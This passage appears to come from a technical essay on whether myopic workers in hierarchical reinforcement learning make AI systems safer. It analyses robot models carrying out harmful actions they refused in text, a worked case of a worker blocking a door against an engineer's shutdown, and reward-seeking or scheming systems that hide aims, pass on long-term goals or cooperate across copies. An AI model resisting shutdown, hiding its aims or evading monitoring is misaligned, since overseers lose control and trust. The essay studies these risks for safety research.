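| Describes its plan in text, after being told that it controls a robot | 84% |
| Writes code for the robot, without camera images | 25% |
| Moves the gripper, using camera images | 19% |
| Moves the gripper, with a list of the objects as well | 18% |
| Moves the joints, using camera images | 19% |

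Results were similar on a physical robot, where models controlling the gripper refused in 18 per cent of 612 trials. Three models that controlled the joints refused more often, in 41 per cent of 252 trials. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text but never refused on the physical robot.

The list of objects rules out the simplest explanation, that the models couldn't tell what was in front of them. With the same list, they refused to put the can on the burner in 51 of 70 text samples but never when they controlled the gripper. Misidentifying objects did contribute in other trials, where some models took the doll for a bag. In others, a model read the labels on two cleaning products that are dangerous together and still tried to mix them. In a few trials, GPT-5.6 Sol identified the doll correctly and stabbed it anyway, although it had refused to do so in text. Sun and colleagues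 point out that stabbing a doll isn't inherently violent, so the result matters because the model's behaviour changed.

They used only one wording for each task and few trials per combination, and a language model labelled the simulated results. They also note that models may refuse more often when they recognise a test, so the measured refusal rates could be higher than in ordinary use. The drop is too large for these problems to explain, though the exact percentages may be unreliable. It also agrees with earlier studies they cite, in which models that had learned to refuse in conversation often didn't refuse when acting as software agents.

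Some developers add protections beyond the executor. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes several layers, from reasoning about the meaning of a request down to physical systems that prevent collisions.

### What refusal depends on

A worker that reliably refuses harmful commands may still carry out commands to gather resources, because "pick up the key" and "collect more wood" are ordinary requests that a sensible worker would normally follow. Steps that are harmless individually can add up to a harmful plan. Under information hiding, the worker receives only the current command, so it lacks the information to judge the plan.

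To refuse a command, a worker must be able to recognise something objectionable in the command or its likely results, and its training must have made it act on that recognition. The length of its horizon provides neither the ability nor the training. Chen and colleagues got very different behaviour from π0 by changing the demonstrations it learned from, without changing how far-sighted it was.

A short horizon can remove a worker's reason to refuse a command. Suppose a worker earns 1 for putting a can on a burner, which takes 8 steps, and loses 10 if the can bursts at step 60. With a γ of 0.99, the reward is worth 0.92 and the loss 5.5, so the worker does better to refuse. With a γ of 0.95, the reward is worth 0.66 and the loss only 0.46, so it complies. A strictly myopic worker on an 8-step command complies however large the loss is, because the can bursts after the command ends.

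If the designer instead subtracts 10 as soon as the can touches the burner, all three workers refuse, including the strictly myopic one, because the penalty now arrives while the command is still running. To refuse, they must be able to tell a can of compressed air from a can of soup.

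## What does limit the manager: skill, chance and the range of subgoals

The fourth premise of the pass-through argument is that nothing else about the worker's short horizon stops the manager's plan. Managers do fail, as those in Ant Fall usually did, and the safety hope depends on why. One way to find out is to imagine a worker with the same skill and commands but an objective that also counts later events. If the manager would still fail, the short horizon wasn't the cause.

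### The range of subgoals

A manager can bring about only what its subgoals can call up. Nachum, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much a manager can lose in this way. (They are the team that built HIRO.) They treat a subgoal as a label for a short behaviour. A function f turns each state into a code, such as the robot's position, and the manager picks a code g. A mapping Ψ(s, g) then gives the k-step behaviour that the worker carries out from state s. Normally this is the behaviour that maximises the expected value of

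−D₁ − γD₂ − … − γᵏ⁻¹Dₖ

where Dⱼ is the distance between g and the code of the state after j steps. The sum stops at the end of the command, so this worker is strictly myopic, unlike HIRO's.

The sub-optimality of Ψ compares two managers. One has to work through Ψ, and the other may choose any k-step behaviour at all. The unrestricted manager can do as well as the best flat policy, because the next k steps of that policy are themselves a k-step behaviour. The sub-optimality is the largest gap between the two in any state:

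SubOpt(Ψ) = maxₛ [V*(s) − V_hier(s)]

Their Theorem 3 puts an upper bound on this gap. For each possible k-step behaviour, find a subgoal that makes the worker end up in much the same places. Let εⱼ be the total variation distance between the two behaviours after j steps, which is 0 if they lead to each state with the same probability and 1 if they never lead to the same state. Average these distances over the command, with weight γʲ⁻¹ on each step before the last and γᵏ⁻¹/(1 − γ) on the last. If the average is at most ε for every state and every behaviour, then

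SubOpt(Ψ) ≤ Cε, with C = 2γR_max / ((1 − γ)(1 − γᵏ))

where R_max is the largest reward in absolute size. (Nachum and colleagues write C with the sum of the weights in it, but that sum is always 1/(1 − γ).)

With γ at 0.99 and k at 8, the last step carries 93 per cent of the weight. The loss therefore depends mainly on whether the subgoals can reproduce the states in which short behaviours end, and much less on the route to those states. The worker's horizon doesn't appear in the theorem. A companion result shows that, if the code f is good enough, the same limit on the loss applies to a worker whose objective stops at the kth step but gives that step 100 times the usual weight. A worker whose objective leaves out everything after its command can therefore still serve a far-sighted manager well, provided that the objective gives enough weight to the state in which the command ends.

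The bound is useful only when the subgoals miss very little. For the same γ and k, and rewards between −1 and 1, C is about 2,560. No two policies can differ in value by more than 200, so the theorem adds no information unless ε is below about 0.08. A single missing behaviour can push ε above 0.9, even if that behaviour is useless for the task, such as turning to face a wall.

The experiments give a better idea of how much the range of subgoals matters in practice. Nachum and colleagues trained hierarchical agents on simulated robot tasks and varied how the manager's subgoals were encoded. They tried the robot's position, the whole raw observation, encodings from standard compression methods and an encoding learned by optimising their bound. Outside the simplest tasks, only the encoding learned with their bound came close to the hand-picked position encoding, and most of the others made no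 progress. Their method also changed the worker's reward slightly. When the task was to push a block through a maze, the encoding it learned responded much more to the block's position than to the robot's.

A code can also leave out information the worker needs to act. Hyeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations*, give the example of an agent on a line of whole numbers that can step left or right. The distance to the goal is enough to compute the goal's value exactly. But a code that contains only this distance is the same for a goal one step to the left and a goal one step to the right, so no worker can use it to decide which way to go.

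They then tested the problem on robot tasks with cubes, using an oracle that supplied subgoals from an optimal path. Workers that received these subgoals in a code trained to predict values succeeded much less often than workers whose code was trained along with their own actions. Even a perfect manager would often have failed with the code trained to predict values, and lengthening the worker's horizon wouldn't restore the information missing from it.

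### Chance

In a deterministic world, a manager loses nothing by naming only subgoals within k steps. Chance can spoil this, because the worker may miss even a nearby subgoal. Zhang and colleagues measure the problem with the transition mismatch rate:

μₖ = max | Pᵏ(s′ | s, g) − Σₓ Pᵏ(s′ | s, x) Pᵏ(x | s, g) |

Here Pᵏ(s′ | s, g) is the probability that an optimal worker with subgoal g goes from s to s′ in k steps, and the maximum is over all s, g and s′. The sum describes the case where the manager replaces g with a state x drawn at random from the places where g would have taken the worker.

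Suppose an order to head for a distant tower takes the worker to a bridge with probability 0.9 and to a ford with probability 0.1. An order to go to the bridge or the ford succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the worker to the other place. The substitute, which orders the bridge with probability 0.9 and the ford with probability 0.1, then takes the worker to the bridge with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 instead of 0.9, a mismatch of 0.08.

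Their Theorem 2 says that some manager restricted to nearby subgoals loses at most

μₖkR_max / (2(1 − γ)) + γμₖkR_max / (2(1 − γ)²)

compared with the best unrestricted manager. For a mismatch of 0.01, a k of 8, a maximum reward of 1 and a γ of 0.99, this comes to 4 + 396 = 400. The greatest possible value is kR_max/(1 − γ) = 800, so even a mismatch of 1 per cent leaves room for the loss of half of everything the manager could ever earn. At 2 per cent the bound reaches 800 and rules nothing out.

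For the bridge and the ford, the bound would be 3,200, but the actual loss is zero because the manager can name the bridge as the subgoal and get the same result as naming the tower. The theorem's bound comes from one way of replacing distant subgoals, and a manager may have better ones.

There is also a problem with how Zhang and colleagues define the mismatch. They use the largest difference in probability for any single end state, but the standard argument for a bound of this form requires the sum of the differences over all end states. If chance scatters the worker over thousands of states, each difference can be tiny while the total is large. Using the sum instead of the maximum makes the bound safer but even looser.

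Theorem 2 also compares two kinds of manager, so it leaves out a loss they share. A manager that has issued a command normally waits until the command ends, even if chance has made another command better. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, separate two parts of this loss. In their small grid world, the manager loses 1 point at every step. A manager that learns with fixed commands and keeps to them scores −12 on average. The same manager scores −11 if it may choose again at every step, and −8 if it also trains for doing so.

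Waiting therefore adds four steps to a task that could take eight. The delay comes from how often the manager may decide, not from the worker's horizon. A designer can avoid it by letting the manager choose at every step, as SHARSA does, but the manager has to be trained for how often it will choose. When Liu and Jing made the manager trained to choose at every step wait for each command to end, it scored −14, the worst of the four.

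### Reliability over many commands

In the key-and-gate example, the manager could take a door worth 0.97 or send the worker through three commands to a gate worth 78.6. Suppose the worker completes each command with probability 0.9 and a failure is final, because the key snaps or the robot falls into a pit. All three commands succeed with probability 0.9³, or 73 per cent, so trying for the gate is worth about 57, still far more than the door. A plan of fifty such commands succeeds only 0.5 per cent of the time.

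If a failure leaves the agent where it was, the manager can give the command again. Each command then takes about 1.1 tries on average, and failures only delay the prize. The table shows how much of the prize's value is left, compared with a worker that never fails. The values are for a γ of 0.99 and 8 steps per failed try.

| Commands in the plan | Failure is final | Manager can retry |
|---|---|---|
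| 3 | 73% | 97% |
| 10 | 35% | 92% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 65% |

Irreversible failures therefore limit long plans far more than failures the worker can retry. Many of the steps that gain lasting influence are irreversible, so an unreliable worker may well prevent a manager from gaining it. But this protection weakens as the worker becomes more skilled. If each command succeeds 99 per cent of the time, a fifty-command plan with no retries succeeds about 60 per cent of the time.

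An unreliable worker also doesn't necessarily make the manager prefer safer aims. In the three-command example, the gate remains the better choice until the success rate per command falls below about 23 per cent, so a manager whose worker fails two times in three would still do best to send it for the key.

A short-sighted worker forces the manager to use more commands, but this causes more failures only if the handover between commands is itself risky, for example because the worker tends to finish a command off balance. If the risk is the same at every step, splitting an eight-step command with a success rate of 0.9 into two four-step commands gives each a success rate of about 0.95, and the chance of completing both is still 0.9.

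### A worker that changes while the manager learns

A manager learns from records of what happened after its earlier commands, and these records go out of date as the worker improves. Suppose the manager commands a robot to move 4 metres east, and an untrained worker moves it only 1 metre. After more training, the worker could cover all 4 metres, but the old record still shows the command producing a move of 1 metre.

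Nachum and colleagues designed HIRO's relabelling to deal with this. The system keeps the recorded states, actions and rewards but changes the recorded command. It looks for a subgoal g̃ that would make the current worker act as the old one did, by minimising

Σᵢ ‖aᵢ − π(sᵢ, g̃ᵢ)‖²

where aᵢ is the action on record at step i, π(sᵢ, g̃ᵢ) is what the current worker would do, and g̃ᵢ is the new subgoal restated relative to the state at that step. Searching every possible subgoal would take too long, so HIRO tries ten. One is the original command, another is the change that actually took place, and the other eight are random variations on that change. In the example, "move 1 metre east" probably fits the old actions best. The record then correctly shows that an order to move 1 metre leads to a spot 1 metre away.

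Hierarchical Actor-Critic uses a simpler relabelling, which replaces the manager's command with the state the worker reached. Murphy explains that this amounts to assuming the worker is already optimal. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) reports that both kinds of relabelling sped up learning on a U-shaped ant maze, and that HIRO's did better.

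Neither method fully solves the problem. *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning* (2026) points out that replacing the command with the end state works only if the manager's reward doesn't depend on the path. HIRO can handle rewards along the path, but after it changes a command, the record no longer gives direct evidence about the original one. In the example, the manager still has to find out what "move 4 metres east" would achieve now.

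A far-sighted worker that was still learning would cause the same problem, so this limit doesn't come from the short horizon either. The limit also fades as the worker's behaviour settles, so it is a poor safeguard once training has finished.

### Finding the plan

Even with a skilled, settled worker and a good range of subgoals, the manager still has to discover which plan earns reward. In a fully observed world, a flat policy can always do as well as a hierarchy, yet hierarchical agents solved tasks on which flat agents made almost no progress. Nachum, Tang and colleagues tried to explain the difference in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (2019), using four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze or pushes blocks.

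Researchers tested four explanations for why hierarchy helps. Longer-lasting commands might make learning easier by shortening the chain of decisions, or improve exploration by keeping the robot on one course for a while. Subgoals such as "move two metres north" might also be easier to learn about than forces on the robot's joints, or trying them at random might work better than trying random forces.

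To separate subgoals' effect on learning from their effect on exploration, they trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside HIRO. Thirty per cent of its training data came from HIRO's experience and the rest from its own. If subgoals made learning itself much easier, the shadow agent should have done worse than HIRO even with good data. It was competitive on three of the four tasks and only slightly worse in the plain maze, as long as its updates added up rewards over a few steps. Flat agents that used such updates without access to HIRO's experience still made no progress.

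Nachum and colleagues then gave flat agents better ways to explore. One method switched every few steps between an agent that pursued the task and an agent that headed for random places. Another switched between five agents that all pursued the task. Each method matched the hierarchical agents on three of the four tasks. The researchers concluded that most of hierarchy's benefit in these tasks came from exploration, but cautioned that they had studied only a few designs and had not tested whether skills transfer between tasks.

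Later work has found benefits that exploration can't explain. *HIQL* (2023) studies agents that learn from a fixed dataset and therefore never explore. When the goal is far away, neighbouring states have nearly the same value, and small errors in the estimates can hide which one is closer to the goal. With a γ of 0.99, a reward of −1 per step and a goal 200 steps away, the states one step closer and one step further away differ in value by only about 0.27. Their values are around −87, so a 1 per cent error is about three times the difference. For a subgoal 8 steps away, the difference is about 1.9 and the value about −7.7, so the same percentage error hardly matters.

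SHARSA's success with a fixed dataset fits this explanation. *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (2026) also cites earlier work showing that an agent can benefit from reusing its solution to a recurring subproblem. It concludes that hierarchy helps by structuring exploration and learning rather than by allowing policies that a flat agent couldn't represent.

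Hierarchy therefore contributes to long-run influence mostly by helping a system find long plans that a flat agent could have carried out but would probably have missed. A manager that explores badly may never discover that the key opens the gate. But a worker with a longer horizon might not discover it either, and the manager's exploration can improve without any change to the worker's objective.

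### When the short horizon does bind

The short horizon can interfere with a plan in at least three situations.

Some behaviour is hard to split at states that the manager can specify. Suppose a robot has to take a run-up and jump over a ditch, and the first command ends at the edge. HIRO's subgoals contain positions but no speeds, so the robot earns the same reward at the edge whether it is running at full speed or has stopped. A strictly myopic worker therefore gains nothing by arriving at speed, even though the next command depends on it. A worker that also counted the reward for landing on the far side would keep running.

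The manager can avoid this problem if its subgoals include speed, or if one command can cover both the run-up and the jump. So the short horizon limits the manager here only when the range of subgoals is also narrow. *Abstraction-Refinement for Hierarchical Probabilistic Models* (2022) shows how much the way a task is divided matters. Its method combines policies that are each optimal for one part of a task, but relies on the assumption that such a combination can be optimal for the whole task.

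Hidden information raises a similar difficulty. Suppose the worker sees a note with a door code during one command and needs the code three commands later. If the worker's objective ends with each command, training doesn't reward it for remembering the code. Under Dayan and Hinton's information hiding, the manager may never have seen the note, in which case the code is lost. If the worker's objective extended to the door, training would reward it for remembering the code.

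Here too the manager can make up for the worker's limits, if it has memory and observes what it needs to remember. *Hierarchical POMDP Controller Optimization by Likelihood Maximization* (2012) studies controllers for partly hidden environments, with a limited number of memory states at each level. In one test problem, the agent must carry out the same chain of n actions n times and then submit the result. A flat controller needs n² + 1 memory states, which is 101 when n is 10. A hierarchical one then needs only 11 at each level, because the upper level can count the repetitions while the lower level keeps track of its place in the chain and can forget everything when the chain ends.

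A new plan may also need commands that the worker has never practised, because training with short commands gives it practice only at the short trips that happened to occur. *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping* (2025) describes a version of this problem in systems that learn from recorded data. These systems usually draw their subgoals from states that appear exactly k steps later in the recordings. If k is 8 and the recorded agent wandered, the subgoal may be somewhere that a good worker could reach in 5 steps. The places that a good worker could only just reach in 8 steps then never appear as subgoals, so the manager doesn't learn to use them.

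The short horizon is only part of the cause. A worker that had learned to reach distant targets might find its own way to the final destination from a single command, but it too would need training on long trips. *Flattening Hierarchies* also reports that subgoals from recordings work well in practice when the final goals come from the same recordings. The problem is more likely when the manager's goal is somewhere new, and it lessens if the worker can keep practising.

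### An upper bound is not a guaranteed loss

The theorems of Nachum and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues show only that a manager loses no more than a certain amount. Researchers who want good performance need such an upper bound, but a safety claim requires a lower bound, which would guarantee that the manager loses at least a certain amount of influence. An upper bound of 400 on the loss is compatible with a loss of 0, so a very loose upper bound is no evidence that the manager is weak.

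A worker's short horizon does not by itself guarantee that the manager loses anything. In the key-and-gate example, the worker is strictly myopic, yet the manager gets everything that a far-sighted flat agent would. Proving that the manager must lose something therefore requires further facts about the environment, the subgoals or the worker's skill.

Some existing results show losses, but none provides the guarantee that a safety case would need. In Liu and Jing's grid world, the agent loses four steps but still reaches its goal. Their general theorem establishes only that a two-level system that waits for its commands to end does no better than one that doesn't, and the two can do equally well.

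*Provable Hierarchy-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) constructs tasks that seem to suit a given hierarchy, but on which a learner that relies on it incurs a loss proportional to the length of the episode. A loss that large could ruin a long plan. But these tasks were chosen to show what can go wrong, and the paper also gives conditions under which the loss stays small.

Hyeon and colleagues come closest, because they prove that a poor subgoal code leaves an error that no amount of data or training can remove. They split the worker's error in imitating the best policy into two parts:

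error = modelling error + I(A; G | S, Z)

The modelling error can fall to zero with enough training. The other term is the information that the true goal G provides about the right action A beyond what the state S and the code Z already provide. On the line of whole numbers, if goals to the left and right are equally likely and the code contains only the distance, this term is one bit. A worker that sees only the state and the code then can't expect to choose the right action more than half the time.

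This guaranteed minimum applies to errors of imitation, not to lost reward or influence. If the exits at both ends of the line are equally good, a worker that goes the wrong way half the time loses nothing. The minimum comes from the subgoal code, so it would be the same for a worker with a horizon of a thousand steps.

If we know the range of subgoals, we can easily derive a minimum loss of influence. If no behaviour the manager can call up ends with the key in hand, the manager can't open the gate and loses at least 77.6 of its possible 78.6 in influence. This holds for any manager and any worker horizon, as long as the list of behaviours is complete.

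## What a worker's short horizon does for safety

If the worker is strictly myopic, training encourages long-range planning only in the manager, rather than at both levels as it does when the worker is far-sighted. The manager may still have as much influence as it would with a far-sighted worker.

Suppose a strictly myopic worker has 8 steps to reach a desk 6 steps away, and fetching a spare battery on the way would add 2 steps. With a reward of 1 on arrival and a γ of 0.99, going straight to the desk scores 0.94 and fetching the battery first scores 0.92. The battery might be useful later, but the worker is trained only on reward it gets before the command ends, so fetching the battery just lowers its reward. For the same reason, it has no trained incentive to stop engineers from replacing it next week or to help later copies of itself. If the manager's plan requires the battery, the manager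 has to command the worker to fetch it, and someone can inspect that command.

### Incentives within a command

A strictly myopic worker can still have a reason to resist an interruption. Suppose the manager keeps a robot in a storeroom by repeating the same 8-step command, and the worker earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends there. At step 20, an engineer will come in and switch the robot off. The worker can block the door to keep the engineer out, but this takes 2 steps, during which it earns nothing. The table gives the worker's discounted reward, with γ = 0.99, if it never blocks the door and if it blocks the door at the start of the command.

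| Worker | Never blocks the door | Blocks it at once |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly myopic, first command (steps 1 to 8) | 7.7 | 5.7 |
| Strictly myopic, third command (steps 17 to 24) | 3.0 | 5.7 |
| With a critic like Director's, first command | 17.4 | 98.0 |

The strictly myopic worker does better to leave the door alone until the third command. The engineer is due before that command ends, so the worker then has a reason to block the door if it has learned to predict the visit. A worker with a critic has that reason from the start, because its critic estimates future reward as if the current subgoal will stay in force. The manager does keep it in force by repeating the command.

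Engineers could avoid giving a strictly myopic worker this incentive by switching the system off or replacing the worker only between commands. In Director's ant mazes, they would wait at most 0.16 seconds for a command to end. If a command lasted a day, waiting could be dangerous, and the worker would have much longer to acquire whatever helped it complete the command.

*Fitness-Seekers*, a January 2026 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes a similar point about systems that seek reward. It defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward. For a strictly myopic worker, those are the actions it takes under a single command. The essay argues that a system rewarded after building one training environment is unlikely to have time to disempower humanity first, but a system that treats its whole deployment as one episode might.

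Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, a follow-up from May 2026, therefore suggests giving such systems smaller tasks. A developer could give many systems narrow tasks, such as making one part of training more efficient on a small share of the budget, instead of telling one system to "advance the frontier of AI capabilities". But the systems would work together less well, much as bureaucracy slows a large organisation.

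Short-sighted systems may also be less likely to cooperate with one another. Redwood Research (2026) argues that training would remove cooperation between episodes, because a cooperating system gives up some of its current reward. The worker that fetches a battery for its successor, for example, gives up 0.02. But *Fitness-Seekers* warns against relying on such selfishness. A system that later gained control of the reward could reward the earlier actions that had helped it while giving up almost nothing, so even a slight tendency to return favours might sustain cooperation.

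A short horizon makes workers less likely to pursue a long-range plan of their own, but it doesn't stop them from carrying out the manager's. The manager already coordinates the workers, so they don't need to arrange this among themselves.

### When training counts later commands by accident

Removing later rewards from the objective doesn't always make a learner ignore them. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) describes a test in which an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its future self. Defecting always increases the current reward and reduces the next one, so an agent trained only on the current reward should always defect. In one set of results, reproduced in Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), three agents learned to defect, but two others cooperated almost 90 per cent of the time.

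Carlsmith's tentative explanation is that the agent's averages can mix up the effects of one choice with those of the previous one. Suppose cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 at the next step, and the agent's choices come in streaks. If 90 per cent of its cooperative choices follow another cooperative choice, cooperating earns 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 on average. If only 30 per cent of its defections follow a cooperative choice, defecting earns 0.3. The agent therefore rates cooperation higher, even though defecting would have earned it 0.5 more at any given step. It would avoid this mistake if it compared the two choices only when its previous choice was the same.

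A worker that keeps receiving the same subgoal is in a similar position, because its actions under one command affect its reward under the next. Blocking the storeroom door during the first command lowers its reward immediately and raises it two commands later. A strictly myopic objective gives the worker no incentive to block the door, but a learning method that fails to separate the two effects could still reinforce the behavior.

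Carlsmith adds that an outer loop, in which developers select between whole training runs, can also favour behaviour that brings benefits across episodes. Research on hierarchical reinforcement learning often includes such a loop. For each method, Vezhnevets and colleagues trained 100 agents with randomly chosen settings and plotted the average score of the best five. If engineers chose a worker for real use this way, they would favour workers whose behaviour happened to help with later commands, even if they had trained every worker on a strictly myopic objective. Picking five agents out of 100 is a weak influence compared with millions of training steps, but it would partly undo the separation the designer intended.

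### Useful work from short-horizon systems

Carlsmith argues that short-horizon systems could do much of the work people need from advanced AI, at less risk than systems with long-term goals. He is thinking mainly of AI safety research. A system could write papers, run short experiments, look for bugs in code or test security, and people with AI assistance could judge each piece of work soon after it was finished.

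He extends the argument to ambitious tasks with a deliberately artificial example. Someone wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year but doesn't know how, so they ask an AI for a plan and then for further steps as circumstances change. The AI's only aim is the reward the user gives it for its latest suggestion, and it isn't powerful enough to seize control of that reward. If the user can recognise a good next step but can't think of one, the AI's best strategy is to suggest steps that lead to the billion. The user then gets long-range planning they could not have done themselves from a system whose aim is short-term.

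The AI in this example has a role similar to a worker's, although it does more of the planning. It receives its reward immediately from a supervisor who considers the longer term. But that supervisor is a person who wants a legal and ethical plan and can recognise one, whereas the manager in hierarchical reinforcement learning has learned to maximise a score. Carlsmith's argument therefore supports using short-sighted workers under a trustworthy manager, but it doesn't show that having short-sighted workers makes a far-sighted manager trustworthy.

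Carlsmith has several doubts about his own argument, including that some tasks that matter for safety may be too hard for people to check. He notes that if an AI can persuade its user to reward bad plans, it will probably produce plans that look good but fail, rather than plans for a takeover. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* treats even such failures as a serious danger. A system that does well only where someone might check could produce safety research that looks convincing but is unsound. Work on AI capabilities would suffer less because experiments and benchmarks make it easier to check, so capabilities could advance faster than safety.

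Developers may also be unable to build systems with only short-term aims, or may find that such systems can't compete with long-horizon ones. A powerful short-term system may also be easy to turn into a dangerous long-term optimiser. This worry, which Carlsmith shares, applies directly to hierarchy, because adding a far-sighted manager is one way to make that change. He distinguishes, though, between a system that someone could use dangerously and one with dangerous aims of its own. He thinks people may well train long-horizon systems anyway, because they want things such as the highest possible profit in a year's time.

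### Short-term aims that give way to longer ones

A network trained on short tasks can learn an aim that extends beyond them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of an agent that earned reward for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of each level. It learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Similarly, a worker that mostly practises recharging a robot might learn to keep the battery full at all times. Its training scores wouldn't reveal this aim, which might appear only when the worker received a command unrelated to the battery.

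In the two Redwood essays, Mallen discusses a family of short-term aims in systems built on language models. He calls a system a fitness-seeker if it aims at whatever leads training to select it, or at something closely connected to this. It might seek reward for the current task, reinforcement of its current action or selection for deployment. Mallen suggests that training might favour these aims over longer-term ones because a system with a secret long-term goal has to reason that a high score will help it reach that goal. This extra reasoning doesn't improve its score, so it may fade during training.

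Developers are more likely to notice short-term aims than long-term ones. A system with a long-term goal can behave well for years while it waits for a good opportunity, whereas one that seeks reward only for its current task has to act now. Developers could exploit this with what Mallen calls an honest test, in which they give the system full control of its own training in an isolated environment and truthfully tell it so. A system that seeks only current reward should set its reward to the maximum, even if developers then decide not to deploy it. But it may not believe the offer, and repeatedly training against failures on the test may produce a system that distrusts such offers or hides its aims so that developers will deploy it.

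Long-term goals may also replace short-term ones. Mallen expects real systems to have mixed motives, including some weak long-term ones. A system with a long-term goal gains from recruiting other copies to pursue it, while a system that seeks only current reward has little reason to pass that aim on. If a single copy acquired a long-term goal, perhaps during an unusually ambitious task, it could spread the goal through memory files, messages or shared code, so such goals could become common even if they rarely arose.

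Someone else might also exploit a system's short-term aim. Another 2026 post from Redwood Research describes how a hostile country, or an AI that had already taken over, could promise to reward a system later for helping now. A short horizon might not protect against this, because the system could count the later reward as reward for its current action.

Mallen acknowledges that these arguments are speculative. Most of them require a system that can reason about its own training and communicate with other copies. There is no evidence that a worker like Director's, which turns a state and a goal into movements, can do either, so these risks are remote in today's hierarchical robots. They would be more serious if a developer used a language model as the worker and let it keep a memory from one command to the next. A strictly myopic objective wouldn't prevent an aim from spreading through that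 memory. Mallen recommends limiting communication channels that people can't read and continuing to check the system's aims after deployment.

### How readable the subgoals are

If most of the long-range planning happens in the manager, people can monitor it by reading the manager's subgoals. Klissarov and colleagues point out that people can follow skills such as "reach the stairs" much more easily than a list of forces on a robot's joints. People can also correct the robot at that level. The paper adds that not all hierarchical methods produce readable behaviour.

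Director's subgoals are unusually easy to inspect. Its manager sets each goal by making eight choices with eight options each, which allows about 16.8 million goals, and the world model can turn any of them into an image before the worker acts. Hafner and colleagues suggest that people could use these images to investigate failures and sometimes to intervene if someone was watching. In the ant mazes, the manager issues about six goals a second, or 375 per episode, so a program would have to do the live monitoring.

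The images are also incomplete. When Director controlled a simulated walking robot, the images of its goals showed the robot leaning forward with both feet off the ground. Hafner and colleagues think the goals probably also included a high forward speed, because a goal vector can include velocities that a still image doesn't show. An image of a robot at a door might therefore look the same whether the goal was to stop there or to hit the door at full speed.

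Goals in feudal networks are harder to read because the system can't turn its learned directions into images. Vezhnevets and colleagues matched each goal to a later frame, but this works only after the worker has acted, and it always finds a best match, even a poor one.

How the two levels train together also affects whether a goal has a clear meaning. Vezhnevets and colleagues kept the worker's training signal from shaping the manager's goals because they expected it to turn the goals into internal variables with no particular meaning. A version without this separation, whose worker also had no goal reward, performed much worse.

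*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog* (Saleh, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) found the opposite effect on performance in a chatbot whose manager chooses a list of numbers for each reply and whose worker chooses the words. People rated its conversations on four seven-point scales, and the ratings added up to 14.5 when the worker's training signal also shaped the manager and 12.2 when it didn't. A designer who wants readable subgoals may therefore have to accept worse performance on some tasks.

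Even a perfectly readable subgoal doesn't reveal its purpose. An image of more wood in the inventory looks the same whether the manager will use the wood for a table or a barricade. A series of subgoals reveals more, but the system may have collected the wood before the pattern becomes clear. Director's manager has separate critics for task reward and novelty, and because its goals are states, an auditor could check the value each critic assigns to a goal. Those values might show whether the critics predicted task reward or novelty from the goal, but not which plan the goal belonged to.

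### Damage that appears after the command

A strictly myopic worker is indifferent to what happens after its command ends. This keeps it from hoarding, but also from avoiding delayed damage, such as a can that later bursts on the burner. Suppose a 6-step shortcut to the desk cracks a pipe, which floods the room at step 500 and reduces environment reward by 20 points, while a safe route takes 8 steps. A worker rewarded only for reaching the desk takes the shortcut because it earns 0.02 more reward that way than by the safe route.

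The manager's reward accounts for the flood, but the manager can prevent the flood only by changing its commands. This problem follows directly from Dayan and Hinton's reward hiding.

Saleh and colleagues identify this weakness in workers that learn only from subgoal rewards, and give the environment's reward to both levels. They reward their chatbot for positive sentiment, asking questions and staying close to what the user said, and penalize it for repetition and toxic language. Each level could have its own mixture of rewards, but for simplicity they use the same one for both. The worker's return sums rewards until the end of the conversation, so its training can connect a choice of words with consequences several turns later.

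Their experiments didn't include a worker that learned only from subgoals, so we can't tell how much the shared reward helped. Training models to be less toxic cut the share of replies with a swear word from 1.5 per cent to less than 0.5 per cent, but a flat system that learned word by word reduced toxicity just as well. The training conversations also lasted only seven utterances, which is too short to test whether a worker can learn to avoid damage that appears much later.

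As with the can on the burner, the worker avoids the damage only if its horizon is long enough. With the environment reward at full weight, the flood lowers the worker's discounted return by 0.13 at a γ of 0.99, which is enough to outweigh the shortcut, but by almost nothing at 0.95. The repair therefore works by making the worker less myopic. A worker that counts environment reward 500 steps away may also have a reason to fetch the spare battery without an order.

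An immediate penalty for cracking the pipe would let the worker stay strictly myopic, provided someone had foreseen the damage. But Carlsmith sees training of this kind as one of the pressures towards AI with long-term goals. For example, when developers train a chatbot to refuse to help build a bomb, they usually judge short conversations, but they want it to refuse even if the bomb wouldn't go off for a decade. Similarly, a penalty for cracked pipes could teach a worker only to avoid pipes, or it could teach a more general concern for the building's future, which would make the worker far-sighted again.

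## Where a limit on long-run influence would have to be placed

When the worker is strictly myopic, the manager does the long-range planning, so a limit on the system's long-run influence has to change what the manager aims at or what it can bring about. A designer could shorten the manager's horizon, narrow the range of subgoals it can set, add penalties for what both levels do, or change how training rewards the manager's choices.

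### A shorter horizon for the manager

Lowering the manager's discount factor is easy, but a large enough reward outweighs even steep discounting. In the key-and-gate example, a manager that discounts once per 8-step command still values the gate at 138 with a discount factor of 0.95. It prefers the gate to the door until the factor falls below about 0.40, which gives an effective horizon of less than two commands. A manager that discounts this steeply is useless for most long tasks, including harmless ones, because it values a reward of 1 ten commands away at about 0.0001.

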